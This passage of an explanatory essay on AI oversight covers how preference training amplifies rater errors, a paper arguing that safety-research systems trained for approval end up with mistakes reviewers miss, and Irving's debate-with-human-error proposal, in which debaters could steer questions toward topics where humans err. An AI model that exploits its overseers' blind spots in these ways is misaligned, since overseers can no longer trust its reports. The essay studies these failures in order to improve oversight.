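A rater's average accuracy depends on the mix of answers, and training changes that mix. Suppose raters judge 99% of a model's answers correctly but overrate the other 1%, which are flawed, giving them a reward 2 points higher than the rest. With β = 0.5, as in the earlier examples of preference training, training multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by about 55, which raises flawed answers from 1% of the output to 36%. If their reward is 4 points higher, they reach 97%, and the raters then misjudge most of the answers they see, even though they judge each answer as well as before.

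If training makes no answer more than c times as common as before, the share of misjudged answers can grow by at most a factor of c. If that share starts at 1%, keeping c below 10 keeps it below 10%. Once c reaches 100, the bound is 100% or more and no longer limits the share.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that do safety research. If developers train such systems to produce reports that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice. Asking for more reports may not help, since systems with the same weights and training data tend to make related mistakes. The paper presents an argument without measurements, but it identifies a real gap in any safety case that relies on average label accuracy.

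It names two possible remedies. One is to train on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't check, as in the experiments with weak supervisors. The other is to improve the supervision, for example through debate.

### Assuming that people are rarely wrong

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, breaking a hard question into smaller ones until a person can judge them. The result depends on those few human judgments, and the debaters influence which questions the person judges.

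In 2025 Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a way for debate to allow for human error. He assumed that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from some known distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a claim, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the human answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up no matter which answers, up to a share ε, are wrong.

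Irving pointed out that the choice of distribution is a serious difficulty. Suppose people err on 1% of a million ordinary questions, or 10,000. A debate may need human answers to only 20 questions, and skilled debaters could steer it so that all 20 are among those 10,000. The error rate on ordinary questions would then be a poor guide to errors in the debate. It would be better to measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask. Developers can observe these questions, but they still have to assume that people usually answer them correctly.

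The rule can also be too strict. If only a tiny share of all possible questions bear on a claim, Bob could rewrite every relevant answer. Alice would then lose even if her claim were true and people had answered correctly.

Wei Dai, a researcher who writes on AI safety, objected that nobody can measure ε by experiment when there are no true answers to compare with. Irving suggested that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers, which would give some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this would choose ε for usefulness, not safety.

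More time does not always produce better answers. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning and could then search the internet. Half also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but this gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong.

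In a smaller experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of an older model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. People who also read short arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, the people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who sent none did best. Participants may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. That raises accuracy but doesn't check the model where people know less than it does.

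The participants were not specialists, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods such as multi-round debate. But the experiments show why Irving's suggestion of giving people more time needs testing. Further research by judges who have already seen a convincing wrong answer may not be an independent check. An extended version, *Confirmation Bias* (2025), recommends testing whether extra time helps or hurts when a judge starts with the wrong belief.
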